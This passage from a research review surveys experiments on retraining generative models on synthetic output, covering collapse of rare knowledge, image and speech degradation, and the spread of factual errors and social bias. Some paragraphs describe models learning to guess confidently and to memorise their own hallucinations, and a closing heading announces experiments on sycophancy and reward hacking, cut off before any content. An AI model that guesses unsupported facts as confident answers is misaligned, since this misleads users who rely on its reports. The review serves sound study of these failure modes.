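The most direct test for rare facts is to group questions by how often their answers appear in the training text. *ContinuousBench* (2026) does this with facts that the base models do not know. On its news questions, a model with 4 billion weights scored 14% before training on the real articles and 70% afterwards, with higher scores for facts that appeared more often. Researchers can then train the same model on a synthetic version of the articles and see which facts are missing.

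A related method is to choose a rare group in advance and check whether a model still produces enough of it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the probability that a model's coverage of such a group will fall below a set fraction of its true share within a given number of rounds.

Vocabulary is easier to measure, and several scores are common. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. Distinct-n does the same for sequences of n words. Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with others from the same model, so a high score means repetitive output. Entropy measures how evenly a model uses its vocabulary. Xie and Hu recommend watching for falling entropy, fewer distinct sequences, and early losses on rare names and topics as signs of collapse.

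Two experiments with GPT-2 show how these scores can mislead. One is Srivastava's experiment with plain sampling. In the other, Ming Liu retrained the model for ten rounds and counted grammatical features in each generation's output (*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, 2026).

| Measure | Change from first to last generation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Different words in samples of equal length | −43% | Srivastava |
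| Distinct two-word sequences (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.02 | Srivastava |
| Self-BLEU (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.02 | Srivastava |
| Perplexity on an unseen novel | 3.8 times higher | Srivastava |
| Question marks | −92% | Ming Liu |
| Passive verbs | −56% | Ming Liu |
| Type-token ratio in 100-word windows | +10% | Ming Liu |
| Depth of sentence structure | +45% | Ming Liu |
| Perplexity on the model's own text | −68% | Ming Liu |

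Srivastava's model lost rare words but used the remaining words more evenly. The word "the" fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%, and the chance that two randomly chosen words would match nearly halved, so one common form of entropy rose, which looks like an improvement. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the last generation used more different words than the first, and the loss appeared consistently only in samples of about 8,000 words or more. Liu and Han's reassuring result is therefore harder to interpret, because the share of unique four-word sequences is the same kind of score as those that barely changed in Srivastava's experiment.

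A model's vocabulary can shrink without the model getting worse. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human-written books instead, the model used about a third fewer distinct words but got better at predicting real text. Vocabulary counts therefore need to be paired with an independent measure of quality.

### What disappears first

In theory, the rarest items should disappear first. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) confirms this for a simple model that predicts each word from the few before it. But Ming Liu found that across five neural language models with up to 2.8 billion weights, a feature's grammatical complexity predicted its decline better than its rarity did. In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, while questions, passives and subjunctives declined sharply. Exclamation marks were an exception, falling by 99% despite having the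 lowest possible complexity. The pattern was statistically significant in the other four models and in all five combined, but not in GPT-2 alone.

Languages with less training text may start from a weaker position. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) compared three large models' writing in low-resource languages with human-written test sets and found that all three models used a less varied vocabulary, before any retraining. Over nine rounds of plain sampling, the number of different words Srivastava's models used fell by 29% in English, 10% in Spanish and 35% in Hindi, and the number of different characters fell by 58% in Chinese. The models and texts differed, so the languages can't be ranked from these figures.

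When Srivastava made the Chinese model's sampling slightly more random, Chinese characters fell from 85% of the output to 2%, and Latin letters replaced them. Entropy measured on the model's own tokens rose sharply, so that score did not reflect the loss of Chinese at all.

### How closely the experiments match real training

Most of these models have between 100 million and 3 billion weights, and many of the experiments use wikitext2, which has about 2 million tokens. Hodel and West estimate that commercial training sets are a million times larger. The researchers also fine-tune existing models instead of pretraining new ones, and they usually train on the models' output without filtering it. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are pessimistic in this respect, because engineers filter data heavily. Vu and colleagues reviewed the published training data of the Llama,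 GPT and Phi models and found that developers add new datasets to old ones instead of replacing them.

Experiments also differ in whether each round restarts from the base model or continues from the previous round's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) treats these as separate experiments, because continuing can add damage beyond what the data cause. Srivastava and Ming Liu continued from the previous weights. Liu and Han restarted from the base model, which may be one reason their models drifted so slowly once they had fixed the seed. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes a design closer to current practice, with up to 50% synthetic data, one to three rounds and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

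These differences make the experiments a poor guide to how fast a commercial model would decline, or whether it would decline noticeably at all. The experiments are better evidence of the order in which losses occur. Researchers who worry about the loss of rare knowledge reply that good benchmark scores in today's models are weak reassurance, because such knowledge can shrink before the scores change. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge, and that current evaluation methods obscure these failures.

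Benchmark scores sometimes reveal the decline quickly. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), four code-writing models retrained on their own unfiltered programs scored close to zero on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by the fifth round. That decline was easy to detect because it was severe and because a program either works or fails. A slow loss of rare facts would be much harder to notice. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about rare facts, and a model that knows all 20 scores 80% overall. If its successor forgets half of those facts and nothing else changes, the overall score falls by one point, which is less than the test's standard error of about 1.3 points. The score on the rare-fact questions alone would fall from 100% to 50%.

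## Experiments that retrain image, audio and video generators

When researchers retrain an image generator on its own pictures, distorted faces, blur or garish colours often appear within five rounds. Loss of variety is harder to see, because each picture can look good while the set becomes more uniform. Most of the evidence concerns images. There are a few related studies of speech and video, and hardly any of music.

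### Measuring quality and diversity

To compare generated pictures with real ones, researchers use an image-recognition network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, its features. Similar pictures have similar features. Three scores are common:

- **Precision** is the share of generated images that closely resemble some real image, and it measures quality.
- **Recall** is the share of real images that closely resemble some generated image, and it measures diversity.
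- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and spread of their features, so lower is better.

For a single feature that follows a bell curve, FID is the squared difference between the averages for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. It therefore combines quality and diversity in one score. A generator that produced the same flawless face every time would have high precision, almost no recall and a poor FID.

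### Three ways to run the loop

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three versions of the loop in which models train on earlier models' output. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator from before diffusion models became common, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a small diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They trained each generation's model from scratch.

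| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only generated images | FID rose while precision and recall fell; the digits were illegible by generation 10 |
| Fixed real data | The original real images plus generated ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh real data | New real images in every round plus generated ones | Error levelled off at a value that did not depend on the first model |

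In the fully synthetic loop, the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the network's design causes it.

The result with fixed real data seems to conflict with the language-model experiments, in which accumulating data kept average loss stable. In the face experiment, images from all earlier models stayed in the training data alongside the real photographs, but quality and diversity still fell. One possible reason is that the theoretical bound on error under accumulation covers only chance errors from finite samples. If the cross-hatching comes from a flaw in the generator's design, more samples would not remove it. The experiment also ran for only about six generations, too few to show whether the decline would level off.

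In simulations with bell curves, Alemohammad and colleagues found that when training included fresh real data, adding a modest number of generated samples improved later models, because those samples carried information from real data seen in earlier rounds. Adding too many made the models worse, and the safe amount was smaller when the samples had been selected for quality.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the decline in model quality, which means that error stops growing, and preventing it, which means that later models are at least as good as the first. It reports that no study had yet prevented the decline in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

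### How selecting the best images reduces diversity

Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures look better by keeping them close to the most typical outputs. Alemohammad and colleagues describe its strength with a number λ, where 1 means no selection and 0 means only the most typical output. For a bell curve, selection multiplies the variance of the samples by λ. Suppose λ is 0.7, the original variance is 1 and each round uses 100 samples:

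1. The first model matches the real data, but selection leaves samples with a variance of only 0.7. They all lie near the centre, so they look good.
2. The next model learns from these samples alone, so its own variance is about 0.7.
3. Selection narrows that model's output in turn, to about 0.49.
4. After five rounds the variance is about 0.17, and after 20 it is below 0.001.

Selection also reduces the centre's drift. The chance error in each round's average shrinks with the variance, so after 20 rounds the expected squared drift is about 0.02, compared with 0.20 without selection. The samples stay in the middle of the real data, which keeps precision high, but they resemble fewer real examples each round, so recall falls.

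In the image experiments with a fully synthetic loop, selection (λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits) raised precision but made recall fall faster. The digits stayed legible, but the model eventually produced little more than one version of each. The 2024 review *When AI Eats Itself* shows a similar loss of diversity when a digit generator trains only on its best images.

### Fine-tuning on a small share of generated pictures

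Most people who train image generators fine-tune an existing one. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open text-to-image model. Each of their five rounds used 900 faces, 30 from each of 30 groups defined by age, gender and race. The share of generated faces ranged from 3.3% (one per group) to 100%.

Quality improved slightly in the first round and then fell. By the fifth round, the faces were badly distorted in every mixture, even the one with only 3.3% generated faces. Five rounds on real faces alone did no harm, so repeated fine-tuning alone did not cause the damage. Neither matching the colours of generated faces to those of real photographs nor replacing the worst-looking faces slowed the collapse. After training with 25% generated faces, the model also often put the same distorted textures into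 images for unrelated prompts, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

Bohacek and Farid then trained this damaged model for five more rounds on real faces only. Its average FID returned to the original level, but some faces still had visible flaws. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, averaged 27.3, compared with 35.1 for the original model. They describe this score as nearly back to normal, which seems generous, but they also conclude that the model recovered only partially.

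They could not explain why 30 generated faces among 900 did so much damage, but Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*. They fine-tuned the model for six rounds on sets of Pokémon drawings, handwriting-style illustrations, butterflies and celebrity faces, restarting from the same base model each time. In the Pokémon tests, FID roughly doubled even when 90% of the images in each round were real. Keeping all earlier images did not prevent the decline in quality, and a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, also deteriorated.

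By contrast, when Khelifa and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on artificial data, it remained stable for 20 generations if 90% of the samples were real. With 50% it degraded moderately, and with 10% its outputs gradually scattered. Their real samples were new in every round, whereas Yoon and colleagues reused the same pictures. Repeatedly fine-tuning a large model on a small set of pictures may also amplify minor flaws. It is unclear which difference matters more.

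### Guidance and the direction of the damage

Of the dozen factors that Yoon and colleagues tested, the guidance scale had the largest effect. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model estimates how to change the picture both with the prompt and without it. The software combines the two estimates:

direction = without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt).

A larger g makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At g = 7.5, a common setting, the first round's pictures looked good, but those from later rounds had saturated colours and repeating patterns. At g = 1, pictures grew blurrier until they had no structure. The best values were about 2.5 for drawings and handwriting and 1.5 for photographs.

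Yoon and colleagues explain this with a model from animal breeding. If a farmer breeds only the largest animals, the average size of the next generation rises by the parents' size advantage multiplied by heritability, the share of variation that offspring inherit. High guidance acts like breeding from the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail. Their formula implies that the average amount of detail eventually rises by nearly 0.3 standard deviations per round, while the variance levels off.

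Selection for an extreme feature moves the centre of the distribution, unlike in the bell-curve example, where selection favours typical samples and variance disappears around a nearly fixed centre. Measuring only variance could therefore miss pictures becoming steadily more garish.

### Copying in newer diffusion experiments

A generator can also start copying its training images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 32,768 small photographs of animals and vehicles, then replaced the data with generated pictures in each round. They measured the average distance between each generated picture and the most similar picture in that model's training set. With the larger datasets, early models made new pictures, but the distance fell almost exponentially over the rounds until later models only reproduced their training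 pictures.

The number of training images stayed the same, but they became tightly clustered. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set from the distances between neighbouring images. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying measure, much stronger than that of overall variance. A dataset can keep roughly the same range but have far fewer distinct kinds of picture.

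They then chose training images that were as different from one another as possible. In one experiment that drew a fixed number of images from all accumulated data, this lowered FID at round 8 from 75.7 to 44.7. Part of the benefit probably came from selecting more real images. On a set of faces, 65% of the images the method chose at round 8 were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection, because the real images lay outside the clusters.

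Flow models, which turn noise into a picture by following a learned path, are sometimes deliberately trained on their own output. A procedure called reflow retrains a model on pairs of noise and the pictures it generated from that noise, to straighten the paths so that generation takes fewer steps. Xie and Hu describe a version that adds real pictures to keep this process stable.

All of these experiments used small models or versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about how quickly today's largest image generators would deteriorate.

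### Speech and music

The best controlled evidence for speech covers a single round of training. In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 100 hours of speech, either from real recordings or from one of three larger models. They measured the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong and how closely the output matched a target speaker's voice.

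| Source of training speech | Student's word errors | Student's voice similarity | Teacher's voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.4% | 0.39 | n/a |
| XTTS-v2 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| CosyVoice2 | 5.0% | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| ChatTTS | 9.0% | 0.28 | Not measured |

Training the student model on speech from XTTS-v2 led to fewer word errors than training it on real recordings, probably because the synthetic speech had less background noise. The student imitated voices much less accurately than its teachers did, but training on real recordings did not solve this, so the student's small size and limited data are more likely causes than synthetic speech.

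Having more than 50 speakers in the data barely reduced word errors further, but voice similarity kept improving until about 500 speakers. Speech might therefore stay clear for some time even if repeated training gradually removed unusual voices.

Other speech studies repeat only part of the retraining loop. In *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026), researchers gave a model a voice sample to imitate, then used its output as the next sample. When the model skipped or invented words, the new sample no longer matched its transcript, which led to further errors. The experiment tests robustness rather than retraining because the model's weights never changed.

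*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) repeatedly trains a model on labels for emotion and emphasis that the model assigns itself. It varies the amount of training between labelling rounds to test whether long training leads to collapse or weakens control over expression. Labelling errors could accumulate in such a loop even when the recordings are of human speech.

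There seems to be no comparable controlled study of retraining music generators over many rounds, although people now upload many AI-made tracks to music services. Unusual timbres, instruments and styles might disappear first, as rare items do in other data, but this is a guess. A listener who hears one track at a time would probably not notice the loss.

### Video

Video models can lose smooth motion as well as picture quality. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, warns that training repeatedly on generated video can reduce diversity and reinforce existing biases. It also reports that video often flickers or moves abruptly after a single round of distillation, in which developers train a student model to generate video in a few steps instead of hundreds. Recent work suggests that many distillation methods match the overall distribution of outputs but neglect how the process unfolds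 over time.

Errors resembling collapse also build up within a single long video, without any retraining. A model extends the video by starting each clip from a frame it generated earlier, which is usually worse than the clean images it trained on. *LongVie 2* (2025) trained a model on deliberately degraded starting frames. This improved picture quality but made the video less consistent over time, so the paper added another training stage that gave the model the preceding clip as context.

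Human motion is simpler to model than full video because the data describe only body movements. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies repeated training on generated movements that a physics simulator has corrected. The simulator adds outside knowledge about how bodies can move, which repeated training on raw video would lack.

### How images compare with text

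Damage to images is often easier to spot than damage to text, because a distorted face is obvious while a passage missing a fact or a rarer verb form still looks normal. But the face experiments suggest that removing obviously bad pictures may not be enough. People can detect copying or loss of variety only by comparing many pictures.

People also choose which pictures to post. Yarin Gal argues that this lessens the problem, which is plausible for quality, but the selection experiments suggest that it could speed up the loss of diversity. If everyone prefers the same polished style, variety will shrink, while people who post pictures because they are strange may help preserve it. Similarly, in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), repeated self-training made a language model's outputs more often correct but less diverse.

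Prompting for rare subjects can restore some variety, but it does not guarantee variety within a category. Bohacek and Farid used the same number of prompts for each of the 30 groups, and the faces still became very similar in later rounds when more than 10% of the training images were generated.

Changing the random seed helped in Liu and Han's text experiments, but *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that image generators often produce stereotyped pictures even with different seeds. Its method chooses starting noise on which the prompt has less influence. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) presents a method that increases variety in the current flow models QwenImage and Sana, with little change in how well pictures match their prompts. Neither method retrains the generator, so much of the missing variety must still be in its weights, but a new model trained only on the generator's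 usual pictures would have no access to it.

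## Experiments that trace factual errors and social bias

A student model can pick up its teacher's false statements and social stereotypes in a single round of training. In experiments with small models, factual accuracy fell over repeated rounds, whereas social bias grew in some set-ups, held steady in others and occasionally shrank.

### How a student learns false statements

Training pushes a student model to predict its training text, whether or not the text is true. If a teacher model misdates a battle by a year, training on that text raises the probability the student assigns to the wrong year, just as it would for the right one. Thousands of human-written pages will probably outweigh the mistake if the battle is famous, but if it is obscure, the teacher's sentence may be the only evidence of the date in the student's training data.

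Generated text contains factual errors fairly often. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) used a language model to judge samples of 10,000 documents. It found errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents when the generator had less real text to learn from, and in 8.7% when it had more. About a third of the documents contained nothing the judge could call true or false, so the error rates among the rest were about 23% and 13%. Real documents had fewer errors.

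Developers can try to prevent these errors by giving the teacher a source to work from. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset, SYNTH, in which every fact the student should memorise comes from a Wikipedia passage. The paper warns that some earlier methods let the teacher add claims that were not in the source, and that these claims then spread to the student. SYNTH's reasoning examples also include expressions of doubt, to encourage the student to give the right century instead of a precise but wrong date.

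The training objective also affects which errors a student copies. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores it. The researchers trained teachers to cut lists short after the seventh item, then compared two objectives for training a clean student to match them. Forward KL weights each disagreement between the models by the teacher's probability for a token, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose the teacher ends a list early half the time and the student does so once in 10,000 times. Forward KL gives that disagreement a weight of 0.5 and reverse KL gives it 0.0001, so reverse KL barely moves the student towards the error.

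After 42 training steps, forward-KL students made the error in 25% of samples when the teacher made it in 48%, and in 63% when the teacher made it in 78%. Reverse-KL students almost never made it, although longer training might change that. The error in this test was a shortened list, which is an omission rather than a false claim. In another test, the planted error was a ten-token string that first differed from genuine ID numbers at its third token. Forward-KL students learned to deviate from the genuine numbers but never produced the teacher's string in 2,400 samples. Apparently, a student can learn to make an error in the same place as its teacher without giving the same wrong answer.

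Models can also learn falsehoods from their own writing. Developers often train a model on its own reasoning, keeping only the attempts that end in a correct answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found invented statements in the reasoning of such attempts, where a check of the final answer would not catch them. It then tested whether models learned these claims, using 200 multiple-choice questions that each included the invented claim as an option. The true answer was also an option in 39 of them. On those 39, the model chose the true answer 27 times and the invented claim 8 times before training. After one pass through the training data, it chose the true answer 15 times and the invented claim 14 times, though the sample is small.

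### Learning to guess

Even a teacher model that makes no mistakes can make its student less truthful. Suppose the teacher answers 100 obscure questions correctly and the student knows only 40 of the answers. On the other 60, the student practises giving confident answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. It may memorise those 60 answers, but it may also learn to answer questions in general whether or not it knows the answer.

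An early sign of this problem came from attempts to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its responses. Gudibande and colleagues' *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that the copies improved in style and in following instructions but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers rating the answers had trouble noticing the difference. Developers such as Nvidia now distil coding and problem solving on a large scale, so that part of the finding is dated. The factuality result has held up better, because a student model cannot work out an obscure date by reasoning.

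Gekhman and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the guessing explanation directly. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new facts. The experiment did not use a teacher model, but distillation also exposes a student to unfamiliar facts whenever the teacher knows more than the student. Stopping the training before the student has absorbed those facts should limit hallucination, but the student would not learn them.

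*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. One is that when a model is given an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If so, including responses such as "I don't know" in that data should help. The other is that names from newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

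Teachers can also pass on their own overconfidence. In reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) proposes that this encourages teachers to guess and that distillation then transfers the habit to students. Its evidence comes from questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. When these questions required factual knowledge, students typically failed by inventing a fact.

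On reasoning tasks, the same students often reached the correct answer, started to recheck it and then switched to a wrong one. When the researchers gave the teacher the same partial text, it kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. The students had therefore learned the teacher's habit of checking its work but not its ability to do so reliably, which is different from copying a false belief.

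### Facts over many rounds

Suppose each fact a model knows has a 98% chance of surviving each round of training. If the rounds are independent, about 82% of the facts would survive ten rounds (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82).

Independence here means that a fact that has lasted nine rounds faces the same 2% risk in the tenth as in the first. The actual risk may fall or rise over time. If 2% of facts are so obscure that the first round always erases them and the others are safe, 98% remain after ten rounds. If each round leaves fewer mentions of a fact, the risk rises and fewer remain than the 82% expected under independence. A single round erases 2% of facts in all three cases, so researchers have to run more rounds to tell them apart.

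Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, over about 15 rounds. Each round used 8,000 short Wikipedia passages, of which 25%, 50% or 100% were continuations generated by the previous round's model. After each round, the model answered questions on five subjects, including world religions and US history, from the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

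They describe three stages. At first the model keeps its knowledge. Then it gives more wrong answers, though they are still well formed and confident. Finally its text breaks down and its accuracy approaches the 25% expected from random guessing. The second stage arrived late with 25% synthetic text, about midway with 50%, and early with 100%, the only share that led to the third stage.

One question was why the Spanish went to the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the model initially gave the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By round 6, it answered that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by round 10. Users could not have detected the error from the model's confidence.

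Automatic scores could also be misleading. One score measured whether a model's response followed logically from the correct answer. This score rose again in late rounds of the fully synthetic runs because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect trouble with the prompt format rather than lost knowledge. With 50% synthetic text, accuracy on US history collapsed by round 6 when the prompt included sample questions, but only by round 8 when it asked for a short answer. What the model knew cannot have depended on the wording of the prompt, so it was also losing its ability to handle certain formats. The smallest synthetic share tested was 25%, so the experiment does not show how much harm repeated fine-tuning on short Wikipedia passages does by itself.

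Keisha and colleagues then trained only on passages related to world religions. Accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.84 points with general passages. This is encouraging for specialised models, but the researchers had selected the passages for their similarity to the exam questions, and the result provides little evidence about knowledge outside that subject.

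*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compared two series of medical models, one trained on the previous model's answers and the other on the original human answers in every round. The diseases and chemicals named in the first series' answers matched those in the reference answers less well, and the supplied research text supported fewer of that series' answers. A medical answer can omit or change a drug and still read fluently, so general measures of writing quality are a poor check for these errors.

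### How a majority pattern grows

Social bias can grow without any false statement, because a model favours its most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of women in healthcare. Twice as many are labelled "nurse" as "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two.

If a dataset starts with 200 nurses and 100 doctors, a model that always gives its most likely answer labels every new picture "nurse". The first 300 new labels raise the share of nurses from 67% to 83%, and another 300 raise it to 89%. A model that samples its answers would label two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse", so the share would stay at 67%.

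The strategy that amplifies bias is also more accurate. Always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A developer who selects models for accuracy alone would choose the one that makes the next dataset more biased.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this growth has a limit if people keep contributing data. Suppose that in each round people label m new examples and the model labels k, and all earlier data stay in the pool. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can exceed the bias of its training data. The model's bias then never exceeds the original level by more than

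δ × (m + k)/m.

If the training data have an excess bias of b, the model's labels have an excess of at most b + δ, and new human labels have none. With m new human labels for every k model labels, the excess in the data stops growing when the human labels offset what the model adds, at b = k(b + δ)/(m + k), or b = kδ/m. The next model adds at most δ to that, so the limit is kδ/m + δ. This is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%.

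The experiments used a range of tasks, with the model supplying 80% of the new data in each case below.

| Task and measure | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|
| Photos that are half dogs: share labelled "dog" | About 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| Activities where 70% of the people have the label "female": share the model labels female | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| GPT-2 with random sampling: toxic outputs | 14.5% | 14.5% after 13 rounds |
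| GPT-2 with beam search: toxic outputs | 14.5% | 11.5% after 13 rounds |
| GPT-2 with random sampling: quotation marks per output | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
| GPT-2 with beam search: quotation marks per output | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In the gender task, 20 of the 27 points of added bias appeared in the first model, before any feedback. The later rounds added the other 7, so a developer who tested only for growth between rounds would have missed most of the bias. Activities with mostly male labels became more male at the same time, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

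Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model's output was toxic less often than the human-written sentences it was trained on, 23% of which were toxic. Feedback then reduced toxicity further. The use of quotation marks, which the researchers treated as a sign of repetitive text, rose beyond the predicted limit under beam search. The limit uses an estimate of δ from the first model alone, which can be too low.

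The researchers also tested a remedy for beam search. They trained GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data and its outputs resembled random samples of that data. The last model then averaged 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7. This confirms their explanation, but the remedy is impractical because perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599.

### Minority groups

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how minority groups are affected when image generators and classifiers are both trained on their predecessors' outputs. In one experiment with celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group's share of the generated faces fell to 0% within ten rounds, partly because rare examples are lost when each round samples from the last. Classifiers trained on those faces to predict attractiveness did little better than chance from the start,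 because even the first generator had misrepresented the original photographs.

The majority did not always take over. A generator trained on coloured handwritten digits drifted towards a shape like an 8. The researchers had classed digits of 5 and above as favourable and the rest as unfavourable, so the favourable class came to dominate, but both colour groups remained common within it. Which group loses out can depend on accidents such as the shape a generator drifts towards, as well as on the groups' original sizes.

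Wyllie and colleagues also ran a simpler loop in which only the classifiers changed, each learning from labels its predecessor assigned. Over 40 rounds with coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15%. On the harder of the two datasets of digits, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions widened by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the researchers tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and one common measure of unfairness was zero. The decline appeared only when they tested against the original data, so a developer who discards the original labels can no longer detect the problem.

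### Gender stereotypes in a language model

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on about 28,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then ran five rounds of training on synthetic biographies. The model generated these either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by writing a new one when given three real examples.

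The main measure compares how often the model recognises the profession in men's and women's biographies. A higher score means a larger gap, as when a model identifies male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Training on the human biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2.

| Synthetic biographies | Weights in each round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
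| Continued from real openings | Carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written after three examples | Carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued from real openings | Reset | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written after three examples | Reset | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Three of the four series ended well above their starting point. In the series where the model continued real openings and kept its weights from one round to the next, the errors followed existing stereotypes, with "nurse" shifting further towards women and "professor" towards men. But when the researchers reset the weights, most of the increase came in the first round, which looks more like inheritance in one step than steady growth.

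In the remaining series, the gap rose and then returned almost to its starting level. This is not much of a recovery, because the gap between groups can shrink when a model gets worse for everyone. The model's accuracy at choosing the right profession fell from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score fell from 42% to just under the 25% expected from guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gap widened in all four series while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Their other argument, that perplexity kept improving, is weaker because they measured perplexity on each round's training data, which was mostly the model's own output. A lower value therefore does not mean that the model predicted human text any better.

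Whether bias appears to grow also depends on how it is measured. In the first series in the table, the score on one benchmark of gendered associations doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over the five rounds. On another benchmark, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an alternative, the score rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but fell to 55.6% by the fifth.

### Political slant

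There is less evidence on political opinions. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues (2025) showing that political bias can grow over rounds of training in GPT-2. That model dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result does not show that such growth is typical.

Roe and colleagues tested other traits in models with up to 32 billion weights. None was political, but one was pessimism about Nvidia's share price, an opinion that could in principle spread in a similar way. Their experiments with generated documents covered this opinion and two other traits, and each round restarted from the same base model. A trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs, and it persisted or faded in most of the others. A slanted teacher could therefore produce equally slanted successors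 for many rounds, which is still a problem if millions of people use them.

### Synthetic data that reduces bias

Bias does not always grow, and some researchers generate data to reduce it. In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, Tiwald and Ebert (2021) added fairness constraints to a generator's training and produced a new version of a US census dataset. They report that the new version kept the relationships between attributes while controlling for gender and racial bias, which they checked by comparing predictive models trained on the original and new versions. Tiwald and Ebert both worked at Mostly AI, a company that sells synthetic data.

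Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a dataset have high incomes. A generator under such a constraint could produce records in which the rate is 20% for both. A model trained on these records to assess loan applications would be less likely to favour men. But the records no longer describe the real population, so an economist who used them to study pay would get the wrong answer.

*Beyond Privacy* (2023), a review of synthetic data, says that a publisher of fair data can guarantee the fairness of any model trained on it. Such a guarantee covers only the publisher's chosen definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict.

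Wyllie and colleagues encountered this conflict when they tried to correct bias during repeated training. They filled each training batch by quota, aiming for equal numbers from every combination of group and label. In the chains of classifiers, the quotas substantially reduced unfairness in three of four datasets. With the coloured handwritten digits, however, the difference in error rates between groups began to rise after round 15, even as the groups' rates of favourable predictions became more equal. The difference rose because the quotas deliberately departed from the original labels, which are assumed to be correct when error rates are calculated.

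The quotas did not improve fairness on the fourth dataset, which contained faces from seven racial groups in fairly equal numbers. The first generator had produced too few faces from six of those groups to fill the quotas.

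## Experiments that trace sycophancy, reward hacking and other dispositions

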